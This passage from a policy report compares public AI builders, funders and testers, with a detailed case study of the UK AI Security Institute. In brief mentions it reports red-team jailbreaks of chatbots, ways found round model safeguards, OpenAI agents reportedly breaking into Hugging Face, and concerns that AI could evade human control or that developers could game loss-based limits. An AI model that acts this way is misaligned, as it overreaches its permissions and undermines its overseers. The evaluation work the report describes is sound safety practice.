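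Accounts of its purpose differ. Telecompaper reports that it will work on frontier models, to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) instead describes research on new designs, such as models of the physical world. (Le Fil IA's articles are written by AI and published without human review, so its details need confirming.) The private money is €160 million a year, less than a sixtieth of the annual cost of the CERN for AI plan. That is a respectable sum for exploring unusual designs but far too little to match the leading companies.

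Europe is planning much larger spending on computing centres. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the EU is offering firms €10 billion towards seven centres. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) puts the whole programme at €30 billion, of which only about €1 billion was committed in July, and notes that the chips will still be American. Each centre needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026), and the tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Seven centres would cost about as much as the proposed laboratory. Europe may end up with the buildings that the Centre for Future Generations wanted but no research institution to run them.

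### A Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme

The best-known US proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The programme would have relied mainly on long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, rather than the secret government laboratories that the comparison suggests, so Congress would have been paying existing builders to go faster. Congress has not created such a programme. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to federal science, is closer to the European advisers' idea.

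Chessen and Martell (2025) responded to the commission in a Lawfare article, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They agree that American leadership in AGI is vital but think the commission chose the wrong precedent in the Manhattan Project. That project was secret, military and aimed at one device, whereas the Apollo programme was public and civilian, and its technology spread into many industries. Both took about 0.4 per cent of American output a year, which Chessen and Martell put at $100 billion today, so cost is not a reason to prefer either.

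They worry most about trust. Nuclear power, they argue, never shook off its association with the bomb, and a secret AGI project would give people similar reasons to reject AI. The comparison is partly fair, but high construction costs also did much to stop American utilities from building reactors. They also object that a crash programme would invite China into a contest to build electricity capacity and data centres, which China does very well.

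The Apollo version would pay for AI education, help for small businesses, safety research, shared data, new power stations, and technical approaches that companies neglect. Very little of this involves a government building AGI. Chessen and Martell keep the scale of a national builder but devote most of its work to funding and adoption.

They also hope that a peaceful framing would avoid an arms race. Apollo is an odd model for that, because President Kennedy chose the Moon largely to beat the Soviet Union at something. A public civilian programme may be less frightening than a secret military one, but a rival government will look at the budget as well as the framing. European leaders have also described AI as a competition. At the close of the Paris conference where EFAI began, President Macron said that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to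 help EU compete in AI race*.

### Beijing's two institutes

China has two public institutes that people often confuse, and they made opposite technical bets.

Song-Chun Zhu founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in 2020, after 18 years at the University of California, Los Angeles, with support from the city and national governments and links to Peking and Tsinghua universities. The institute's stated aim is a unified theory of AI that leads to general intelligent agents. Zhu has long doubted that learning from huge amounts of text will produce such agents. He compares systems trained this way to parrots, which repeat what they hear, and would rather build a crow, which works out for itself how to crack a nut. His slogan is "small data, big tasks". In 2023, in a proposal much like the American commission's, he urged China to give AGI the importance it once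 gave to "two bombs, one satellite", the Maoist programme for nuclear weapons and a space launch.

BIGAI's best-known product is Tong Tong, a simulated child that it showed in January 2024. Tong Tong operates in a virtual home, has built-in values and sets itself tasks, such as wiping up spilt milk. The institute compared Tong Tong's abilities with those of a three- or four-year-old. It has also designed a test for AGI that scores agents on physical and social tasks in simulated surroundings. This is serious research, but the institute built both the agent and the test, and Tong Tong has had far less practical effect than the language models that Zhu criticises.

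The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), founded in 2018, also has city and national backing. Its remit is broader, covering basic research, shared tools and ties between universities and companies. It was early to build very large models. In June 2021 it released Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Wu Dao made headlines, but few people used it, and BAAI did not stay at the frontier. China's leading models now come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

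The academy still had considerable influence, mostly through its people. Tang Jie, who led the Wu Dao work, co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who contributed to it, founded Moonshot. BAAI also publishes widely used open models for searching text and tests other developers' systems. It began as a builder but has done more lasting good as a convener, toolmaker and tester. The United States put BAAI on a trade blacklist in March 2025, which shows that a public institute with a civilian remit can still be drawn into an AI race.

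Reliable budgets for the two institutes are hard to find, which rules out comparing their value for money. But BIGAI gives some idea of what happens when an institute with a mandate built around AGI follows one person's theory. If the theory is right, China will have developed an approach that others ignored, but the institute has few alternatives to fall back on if it is wrong, much like Japan's Fifth Generation project.

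### Whether a public builder could keep up

Figures Anthropic released on 4 December 2026 suggest that building models has become much cheaper. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. He attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms.

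A government would pay roughly $140 million to rent enough chips for 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which rent for $2 each. In April 2025, Chessen and Martell thought training a model might cost $100 billion by 2027.

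Le Fil IA reports that EFAI will have 100 million chip-hours a year. If that is right, and the chips are at least as good as the H100, the laboratory could do one training run of this size each year and have chip-hours left over. The British laboratory that EPSRC plans to fund would have 2 million chip-hours a year, so the same run would take it 35 years.

The largest models may have needed more. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's biggest models to have exceeded 10^26. This matters for a public builder because it would be trying to match the biggest models.

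The final training run is also a small part of the expense. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate it would spend close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023, and a $140 million run would be about a third of one per cent of the annual total. Some of the rest goes on serving customers, but a great deal pays for generating training data and for experiments, most of which fail. Kaplan therefore still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

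Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for how experiments and researchers combine:

progress in algorithms ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If a public laboratory had researchers as productive as Anthropic's but spent $1 billion a year on experiments, compared with the company's $40 billion, it would have one-fortieth of the computing power and improve its algorithms at about 19 per cent of the company's pace. If CERN for AI spent its whole budget of roughly $12 billion a year on experiments, its pace would be about 58 per cent of Anthropic's. Both figures overstate the gap because they treat all of Anthropic's spending as research.

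They are also too favourable to the public laboratory because its researchers would probably be less productive than Anthropic's, who work with AI that nobody else can use. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of Kaplan's article, reports that on Anthropic's own index of abilities, its best released model scores 179.4 and the model it was using internally in November scores 186.3. That gap is larger than the one between two successive versions of its Fable model earlier in the year.

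A laboratory with little computing power may also miss the best ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large models much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design saves only about 10 per cent of the computing at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who could test the design only at the smaller scale might reasonably drop it.

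Secrecy is another obstacle. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence to avoid helping its competitors, and a public laboratory would be denied that information too. Even the amount of computing used to train a model is normally confidential, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledges in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He adds that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If a newcomer's methods were ten times less efficient, the same model would take 10^27 operations and cost $1.4 billion, and the newcomer would have to find out by trial and error why its costs were so high.

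On Kaplan's figures, acquiring the methods would therefore cost more than the training run itself. When progress came mainly from larger runs, a rich government could in principle have reached the frontier by paying for them. Now it would have to hire people who know the methods, or rediscover those methods through thousands of experiments while the companies kept advancing.

Following the frontier is easier than leading it, though. Petropoulos and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to the leaders with relatively modest resources. Methods spread through papers, open models and staff who change jobs. A government might well be able to train a decent model a year or two behind the frontier for a few hundred million euros. That could be worth doing if the country wants a model for its hospitals that no foreign supplier can switch off, or one whose workings academics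 can study. Such a model would give the country little say over AGI, because someone else would build AGI first.

The plan for a European laboratory partly allows for this, as it calls for one that is useful from the start and capable of leading "one day". But its estimate dates from early 2025, when Anthropic's annual computing bill was a small fraction of what it is now. Governments that want a builder at the frontier should expect to pay about €10 billion a year for as long as the race lasts, and still be behind for several years. I think that is a poor bet for any single European country and a doubtful one for all of them together.

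### Testing other people's systems

Kaplan's figures strengthen the case for a public tester. Several laws identify the most dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, and California's uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. A testing body whose mandate copied that threshold would have had no duty to examine most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic has recommended since June that the threshold be lowered to 10^25, according to IT之家. But better algorithms will eventually let dangerous models fall below any fixed threshold, so somebody has to measure what the models can do.

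The companies disagree about how. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree limits using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text in its first stage of training. Kaplan replied that this measure does not account for the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the stronger o3.

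Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, because customers don't pay for a low loss. His alternative combines several measures, including tests of finished models and of how much AI is speeding up research. The list is sensible, but both men work for companies that the limits would bind. A public body with its own tests would have no product to protect, and it could compare models from different companies under the same conditions. Kaplan's comparison could not use the same conditions, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

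A body that tests models can be small because the developers have already paid to build them. It also speeds up a race less than one that builds models, since it adds no competitor. Testing could still speed up a race somewhat, because a detailed report on why a model failed at hacking would help its developer fix the failure, and published rankings might encourage companies to compete for a higher place.

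A more serious weakness is that a tester depends on the companies for access. If it sees only released models, it will lag behind them, as a public builder would. Anthropic's November model, for example, was still unreleased in early December. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit resident outside evaluators with access much like an employee's, but they will keep that promise only as long as it suits them.

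If general intelligence is decades away, a testing body still has plenty to do, because current models already break into networks and make mistakes in hospitals. Its main limit is that it can only report on systems other people chose to build, so it can tell a minister that every leading model has the same flaw but can't supply a design without it.

### Funding what companies neglect

Research funding is the way to supply other designs, and Fletcher and Khan, of Salford Business School, give an argument for spending public money on a wider range of them. They start from the view that today's language models were not inevitable. Companies arrived at them through particular choices about data, products and business models, while other projects branched off and stalled. The companies also define the goal. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, reportedly tied AGI to $100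 billion in profits, and a definition like that directs attention to whatever the company already sells.

Academic definitions of intelligence suggest different research priorities. Fletcher and Khan discuss Pei Wang's definition, adapting to an environment with too little knowledge and too few resources, and François Chollet's, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. On Chollet's view, a developer can get a high score with enough data and practice without making the system much better at new tasks. A funder who followed these definitions would support machines that learn from few examples or cope with changing rules. The funder would also ask for openness and attention to users' wellbeing, which Fletcher and Khan make part of the research question.

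Chessen and Martell make a similar recommendation out of concern for national security. They argue that private investment is concentrated on one family of designs, and that the United States would be unprepared if China succeeded with another. Petropoulos and colleagues would fund only programmes that universities and industry were unlikely to pursue without the new laboratory.

Companies may, however, neglect an idea because it doesn't work. Investors have put billions into AI and would presumably pay for a better design if they saw one. Some unusual approaches are also no longer neglected. Yann LeCun, for example, left Meta to start a company that builds models of the physical world, a subject that EFAI may study. The results of 2026 suggest that the mainstream approach can improve further than many academics expected.

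The objection is strongest for ideas that would make money soon. It is weaker for research that is hard to sell, such as proofs that a system will stay within set limits, or for ideas that need ten years. A funder can also tolerate a low success rate. If each of 20 projects had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 88 per cent. That figure is somewhat too high in practice, because projects that share an assumption can fail together.

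Computing costs need not rule this out. At the same prices as before, a trial costs about $140,000 at 10^23 operations, $1.4 million at 10^24 and $14 million at 10^25. A funder could try 20 ideas at the smallest size, the best four at the middle size and the best one at the largest for about $22 million. That would take 11 million chip-hours, and EPSRC's laboratory will have 12 million over six years. Davidson's point about scale still applies, since some good ideas would look mediocre in the first round. The funder could guard against this by promoting one or two projects for their theory instead of their early scores.

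When research is published openly, the funder has little control over who benefits. A method that halves the cost of training would help every competing company, including those the government worries about. A funder concerned about how fast AI is advancing can favour work on understanding and restraining models, though this is hard to separate from work that speeds up progress, because making a model more reliable also makes it more useful.

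### Combining the functions

A body that both builds and tests AI models has a conflict of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained for years that it put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. A public AI laboratory that had spent €30 billion on a model would face similar pressure to play down problems its own testers found. The plan for CERN for AI includes two independent expert boards to oversee the work, but the member countries would make the final decisions, and they would have joined partly to make their economies more competitive.

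Testing and funding fit together better. Testers learn where models fail, and a funder can fund research on those failures. Neither role gives the body a product to defend, although a funder shouldn't evaluate systems that grew out of its own grants.

The choice also depends on when the official expects general intelligence to arrive. If it may arrive within about three years, testing is the only option a government could plausibly get working in time, particularly inside an existing institute. If it is 20 years away, funding has the best record, and a builder would have replaced its chips several times before they mattered. A frontier builder makes most sense if it arrives in between, when the laboratory has had time to catch up and its members are still paying. A government unsure of the timeline could run both a tester and a research fund for well under 5 per cent of the builder's yearly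 cost. It could still train a modest model later, when the methods will probably be cheaper and better known.

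## Hiring staff and securing access before they are needed

A government can set up a testing body for a small fraction of the price of one that builds frontier models, but money isn't enough. It also has to find people who understand the most capable models, then persuade companies to let those people examine them. The UK's AI Security Institute has been doing both since 2023, and its record is the best available evidence on how long they take.

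### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as a taskforce on the most powerful AI models. The British government announced the taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, traces the institute to a meeting that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times feature in The Star, he recalls that the pace of progress had surprised even them.

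| Date | Step | Months since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | The government announces the taskforce and £100 million | 0 |
| June 2023 | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, becomes chair | 2 |
| September 2023 | The renamed Frontier AI Taskforce reports its first research hires | 5 |
| November 2023 | It becomes the AI Safety Institute, and leading companies agree to let governments test new models | 7 |
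| Around the end of 2023 | Model testing begins | about 8 |
| May 2024 | The institute, with about 30 technical staff, publishes its first results | 13 |
| November 2024 | It publishes its first pre-release test of a named model | 19 |
| February 2025 | "Safety" in its name becomes "Security" | 22 |
| April 2026 | It tests Anthropic's Mythos and publishes findings within a week | 36 |
| Mid-2026 | It has more than 100 technical staff | about 38 |
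| October 2026 | The government announces a further £120 million | 42 |
| December 2026 | It publishes results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 44 |

The early recruits came from universities and companies. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director in 2023, and David Krueger of Cambridge also worked with the taskforce. Jade Leung arrived from OpenAI that autumn, and Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind early in 2024.

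Peter Kyle, then science secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. In the announcement, carried in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the government promised closer work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other national security bodies. It also said that the institute would not focus on bias or free speech. Under the new name, the institute could still study threats other than criminals and hostile states. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle told Parliament that some of the danger might come "from the models themselves".

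### How long it took to become useful

The institute could run tests within about eight months. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, drew on two years of testing, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, so testing must have started around the end of 2023. The institute published its first results in May 2024, covering five unnamed models. Several of the models could solve hacking exercises meant for school pupils but struggled with university-level ones.

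Access took longer than hiring. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report in which the Commons science committee found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, although the government had intended such tests to be a focus of the institute's work. The MPs wanted the next government to name those developers. In November 2024 the institute and its US counterpart published their pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

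Those 19 months are probably the best estimate of the institute's lead time. By then it had staff, methods and access, and anyone could read its results. A stricter standard is whether ministers acted on its work, and the clearest public example of that came three years after the start. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws around the world. Six days later the institute published its findings that Mythos was substantially better at offensive hacking than any model it had tested before. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that ministers had written to business leaders about the danger by 16 April. The institute may have influenced ministers earlier in private, so three years is an upper limit.

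The timing example used a lead time of three years. If the lead time is 19 months instead, a new body's chance of being ready before AGI rises from 75 to 87 per cent under the example timeline, and from 40 to 68 per cent under the hurried timeline.

Another government shouldn't count on matching this. Sunak took a personal interest in the taskforce, and the summit he hosted in November 2023 gave it a deadline. Google DeepMind is based in London, and few other governments were trying to hire the same people in 2023. A government that started today would also have to learn the work on much more capable models.

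### Paying above the civil service but below the market

The institute's staff, excluding senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, according to The Star. In its 2025 job advertisements, the top technical salary combined ordinary civil service pay of roughly £69,000 with an allowance of about £76,000, so a specialist could earn more than twice the normal rate for the grade.

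Companies pay far more than the institute. Many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages, and $2 million a year is about ten times the institute's maximum. Shares can widen the gap further. Hogarth sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation seemed likely to reach $900 billion.

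The government could not realistically close this gap. Paying 100 people $2 million each would cost about £150 million a year, more than twice the institute's £66 million budget. Paying them £145,000 each costs £14.5 million. The allowance probably works by making public service affordable for people who already want to do it, rather than by outbidding other employers.

The AI Security Institute therefore has to attract people in other ways. It offers them priority use of public supercomputers and a chance to examine unreleased models from rival companies, which no single company can provide. It also describes itself as a start-up within government. Hiring well-known researchers first probably made it easier to recruit younger ones, who could expect to learn from them. Some employees call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay for a whole career.

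There are no public figures for the institute's staff turnover, so outsiders can't tell how well it keeps the people it hires. Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Peter Wallich, once the institute's senior AI risk manager, now works for an American non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Two moves are too few to show how quickly a staff of more than 100 turns over. But if technical staff stay for two years on average, the institute has to hire about 50 a year to remain the same size, or 25 if they stay for four. A government that copies this model should budget for continuous recruitment.

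The £120 million that ministers announced for the institute on 23 October should help. Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's annual funding from £66 million to £106 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the same package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

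### Why companies open their models

No British law requires developers to show the institute their unreleased models, so the institute has to offer something in return for access. Its red team, which attacks a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, tests companies' models for free and with unusual skill. In spring 2026 the team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes such results to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

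A government has good reason to hire experts before seeking access, because without them it has little to offer in exchange. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore had similar institutes but did not receive it. The British institute's skill may not be the whole explanation, since Britain also has unusually close intelligence ties with the United States.

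The companies still decide how much the institute sees. The institute says it has "privileged access" to their development approaches, but The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models. Both could be true if developers explain their safety measures but keep their training methods secret. The institute could then describe what a finished model does, but would find it harder to predict what the next one will do.

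### What the early start bought

From 10 to 13 November 2026 the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. It also tested two earlier OpenAI models. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
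| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median prices, all 23 successful runs together would have cost less than $7,000. The network was the expensive part. The institute took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design. A government can't buy such work at a few days' notice when a worrying model appears. Even this team underestimated how fast the models were improving. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, had expected the network to withstand them for much longer.

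The test's conditions were easy, with no defenders, for example, so the results do not show that these models could take over any company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked the latest security updates. But the models worked alone, and they might have done better with a larger budget or a human guiding them. The test covered only one developer's models. The AI Security Institute says it expects to test other companies' models later (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

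OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, so the public would have had some warning without the institute. The institute added confirmation from people who don't sell the model. It also published the cost of a successful attack, which companies can use to judge how much protection they need. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences. A government that began hiring only after the Mythos results in April 2026 would publish its first pre-release test in about November 2027 if it moved at the British pace.

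The early start also gave the prime minister technical advice from his own staff. Andy Burnham took office in July, and on 29 November the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to him about AI progress (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He read two passages to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. They believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

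They also warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Some of the directors' evidence came from the institute's own measurements. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still. That raises the growth in task length from about 2.8 times a year to more than 5. This is a serious problem for testers, because if they spend five months building a network, the models they test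 on it may handle tasks twice as long as models could when they started.

The directors wrote a month after ministers had promised the institute more money, which is some reason to read them cautiously. But they acknowledged their uncertainty, and METR, which has no stake in the institute's budget, had already found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

Burnham responded with four principles for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. He wants people to keep control of AI, developers to be open about risks and incidents, independent experts to check developers' work (possibly from inside the companies), and AI to serve the public good. He called the institute a "global asset" and credited Sunak, a political opponent, with founding it.

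### No power to insist

A developer that voluntarily gives access to one model can withhold the next. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Five months earlier, Anthropic had given the institute access to Mythos, which it gave to no other foreign government body. The institute had not become less competent, so good testers alone can't guarantee access.

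The institute also can't stop a release. In a House of Lords debate in June, a peer complained that Anthropic had gone ahead with a release even though the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and Fable 5. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the peer's demand for a legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. Such a power would need a carefully chosen threshold. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so a rule against releasing models with such gaps would have blocked all of them.

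Ministers promised legislation and then became more cautious. In early 2025 the government repeated, in a written answer to the UK Parliament, its election promise of binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful systems, along with a stronger role for the AI Security Institute. That October, asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. By March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was promising to legislate where evidence showed serious gaps (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to ask him whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*,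 2026).

Legal powers would help most with companies that want British customers. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American developer could respond by keeping the model out of the country or using it only internally. Some of the most important systems are internal, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. A British law might secure earlier access to commercial products without revealing much about the models that companies use to build newer models.

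Dependence on companies may also affect what the institute publishes. It shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders can't check whether it softens its criticism to protect its access. No public evidence shows that it has. The December results were blunt, but a company may not object when a government reports that its model is highly capable.

Staff who come from AI companies may hope to return to them. Onwurah's letter raised a related concern about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing the public research funder ARIA. The institute could require people to sell their shares, as Hogarth did, and restrict which jobs they take after leaving. Either rule would make it harder to recruit people who would already be taking a large pay cut.

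Members of Parliament have had trouble getting access to the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting. It then offered a date when members would be away. That is a poor way for a body that mainly produces advice to treat the people who are supposed to hold the government to account.

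*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) asked in October whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. It is plainly fit to advise ministers. It gave them useful findings on Mythos within a week, and the prime minister relied on its letter when he changed the government's position. It is not fit to police the companies, because nobody gave it that job or the powers to do it. Adding those powers might damage a working arrangement, since companies may be less willing to discuss their weaknesses with a regulator. A separate regulator could demand access by law and commission the institute to run the tests. That would cost more and might cause disputes between the two bodies, but the institute could remain an adviser.

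### Whether "advanced AI" helped

The mission refers broadly to "advanced AI" rather than AGI, which matches the institute's founding paper. In that paper, the UK government told the institute to study the most advanced current abilities "and any future developments", so that progress would not catch the country off guard. Because the wording is broad, ministers did not need to amend the mission to include work on superintelligence. When the House of Lords discussed the subject in January 2026, the government's position was that the institute's work on emerging risks would include "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence", according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*.

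The same wording has covered very different projects. In 2025 the institute published a study of how chatbots can change people's political opinions. It also researches how AI might evade human control, and it supports the Alignment Project, a consortium distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow people's goals. A mandate limited to AGI would have made the chatbot study hard to justify, and one that listed only hacking and biological weapons might have excluded all three projects.

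This flexibility also gave ministers more control. Kyle could move the institute towards national security and away from bias without asking Parliament to change a law. Three prime ministers from two parties have kept the institute, perhaps partly because each could emphasise the risks that mattered most to him. But because the wording sets no standard for success, people can more easily disagree about whether the institute is fit for purpose.

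The wording probably mattered less than the people, the money and the support from Downing Street. An "AGI Institute" with the same chair and budget might have hired many of the same researchers and won much of the same access. But it would have had more trouble explaining its purpose in May 2024, when the models it was testing still struggled with university-level hacking exercises. The British staff could treat testing those models as their job, and they had two years of practice by the time Mythos arrived.

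## Counting what the money and the researchers would otherwise do

The British taskforce added a specialist to public research when it hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. Hiring Yarin Gal mostly moved a specialist within public research, because he was already at Oxford and any time he spent on the taskforce came out of his time with students. Critics who object to the opportunity cost of a public AI body are largely worried about hires like Gal.

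The precise version of the objection compares the body with the best alternative the government might realistically have chosen. People often say instead that money for AGI could have paid for hospitals, which is too loose because the same is true of every line in a budget. A critic has to name the alternative, and an advocate has to show that the body is better.

Money may be less scarce than people or computing power. A treasury can borrow more within weeks, but a university needs three or four years to train a doctoral student. If the number of specialists is fixed for now, extra money mainly raises their pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found that American government research spending pushed up scientists' wages. He estimated that the usual studies, which ignore this, overstate the effect of research policy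 by 30 to 50 per cent.

Computing power can be scarce in the same way. A public supercomputer with 5,000 AI chips provides about 44 million chip-hours a year. If a new institute gets priority on a tenth of them, other scientists lose 4.4 million hours, more than twice what the planned EPSRC laboratory would have in a year, and the institute's budget won't show that loss. As AI runs more of the experiments, chips may become scarcer than people, though people will still have to judge the results.

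### How to count displacement

Suppose a body hires 100 researchers, 60 of them from public universities, and so adds 40 to public research. If it spends £20 million a year on them, the annual cost is £200,000 per researcher hired but £500,000 per researcher added. The second figure is somewhat too high, because the universities still have the money for those 60 salaries and can hire replacements. If they fill 30 of the posts with people who would otherwise have left research, the body has added 70 researchers.

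Moving the other 60 can still be worthwhile if they do more valuable work in the body than they did before. The next table counts a year of one researcher's work at a university as 1 unit. It assumes that nobody fills the empty posts and that the 40 outsiders had been doing nothing of public value. The second assumption undervalues the work of any outsiders who worked on safety at a company.

| Value of a researcher's year in the body | Net gain with all 100 | Net gain with only the 40 outsiders |
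|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 90 | 60 |

At a value of 0.8, the full body passes a simple test because public research gains 20 units. But a body of 40 would have gained 32, so moving the 60 university staff caused a loss of 12 that the total doesn't show. An official should therefore assess that move separately. It helps only if each of the 60 is worth more in the new body than at the university.

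That is plausible when the body can offer something a university can't, such as access to unreleased models, or when the work needs dozens of specialists in one place or has to be done this year. If the researchers would do much the same work in their current jobs, paying to move them adds little research.

Counting teaching can reverse the result. If 20 of the 60 are professors who would each have graduated one doctoral student a year, the country could lose up to 100 new specialists in five years, as many people as the body employs. Part-time and joint posts avoid much of this loss. CIFAR's neural network programme displaced almost nobody, because its members stayed at their universities and the institute mostly paid for them to meet.

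### A billion euros for a simulated brain

The Human Brain Project is the best-known recent case of a government committing too much to a grand scientific goal. In a 2009 talk, the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised to simulate the brain's 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer within ten years. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* reports that the European Commission was then looking for "flagship" projects worth at least €1 billion each, partly to help European industry catch up with America's. A secret jury of 25 experts, only one known to be a neuroscientist, chose Markram's proposal and a graphene project from six finalists.

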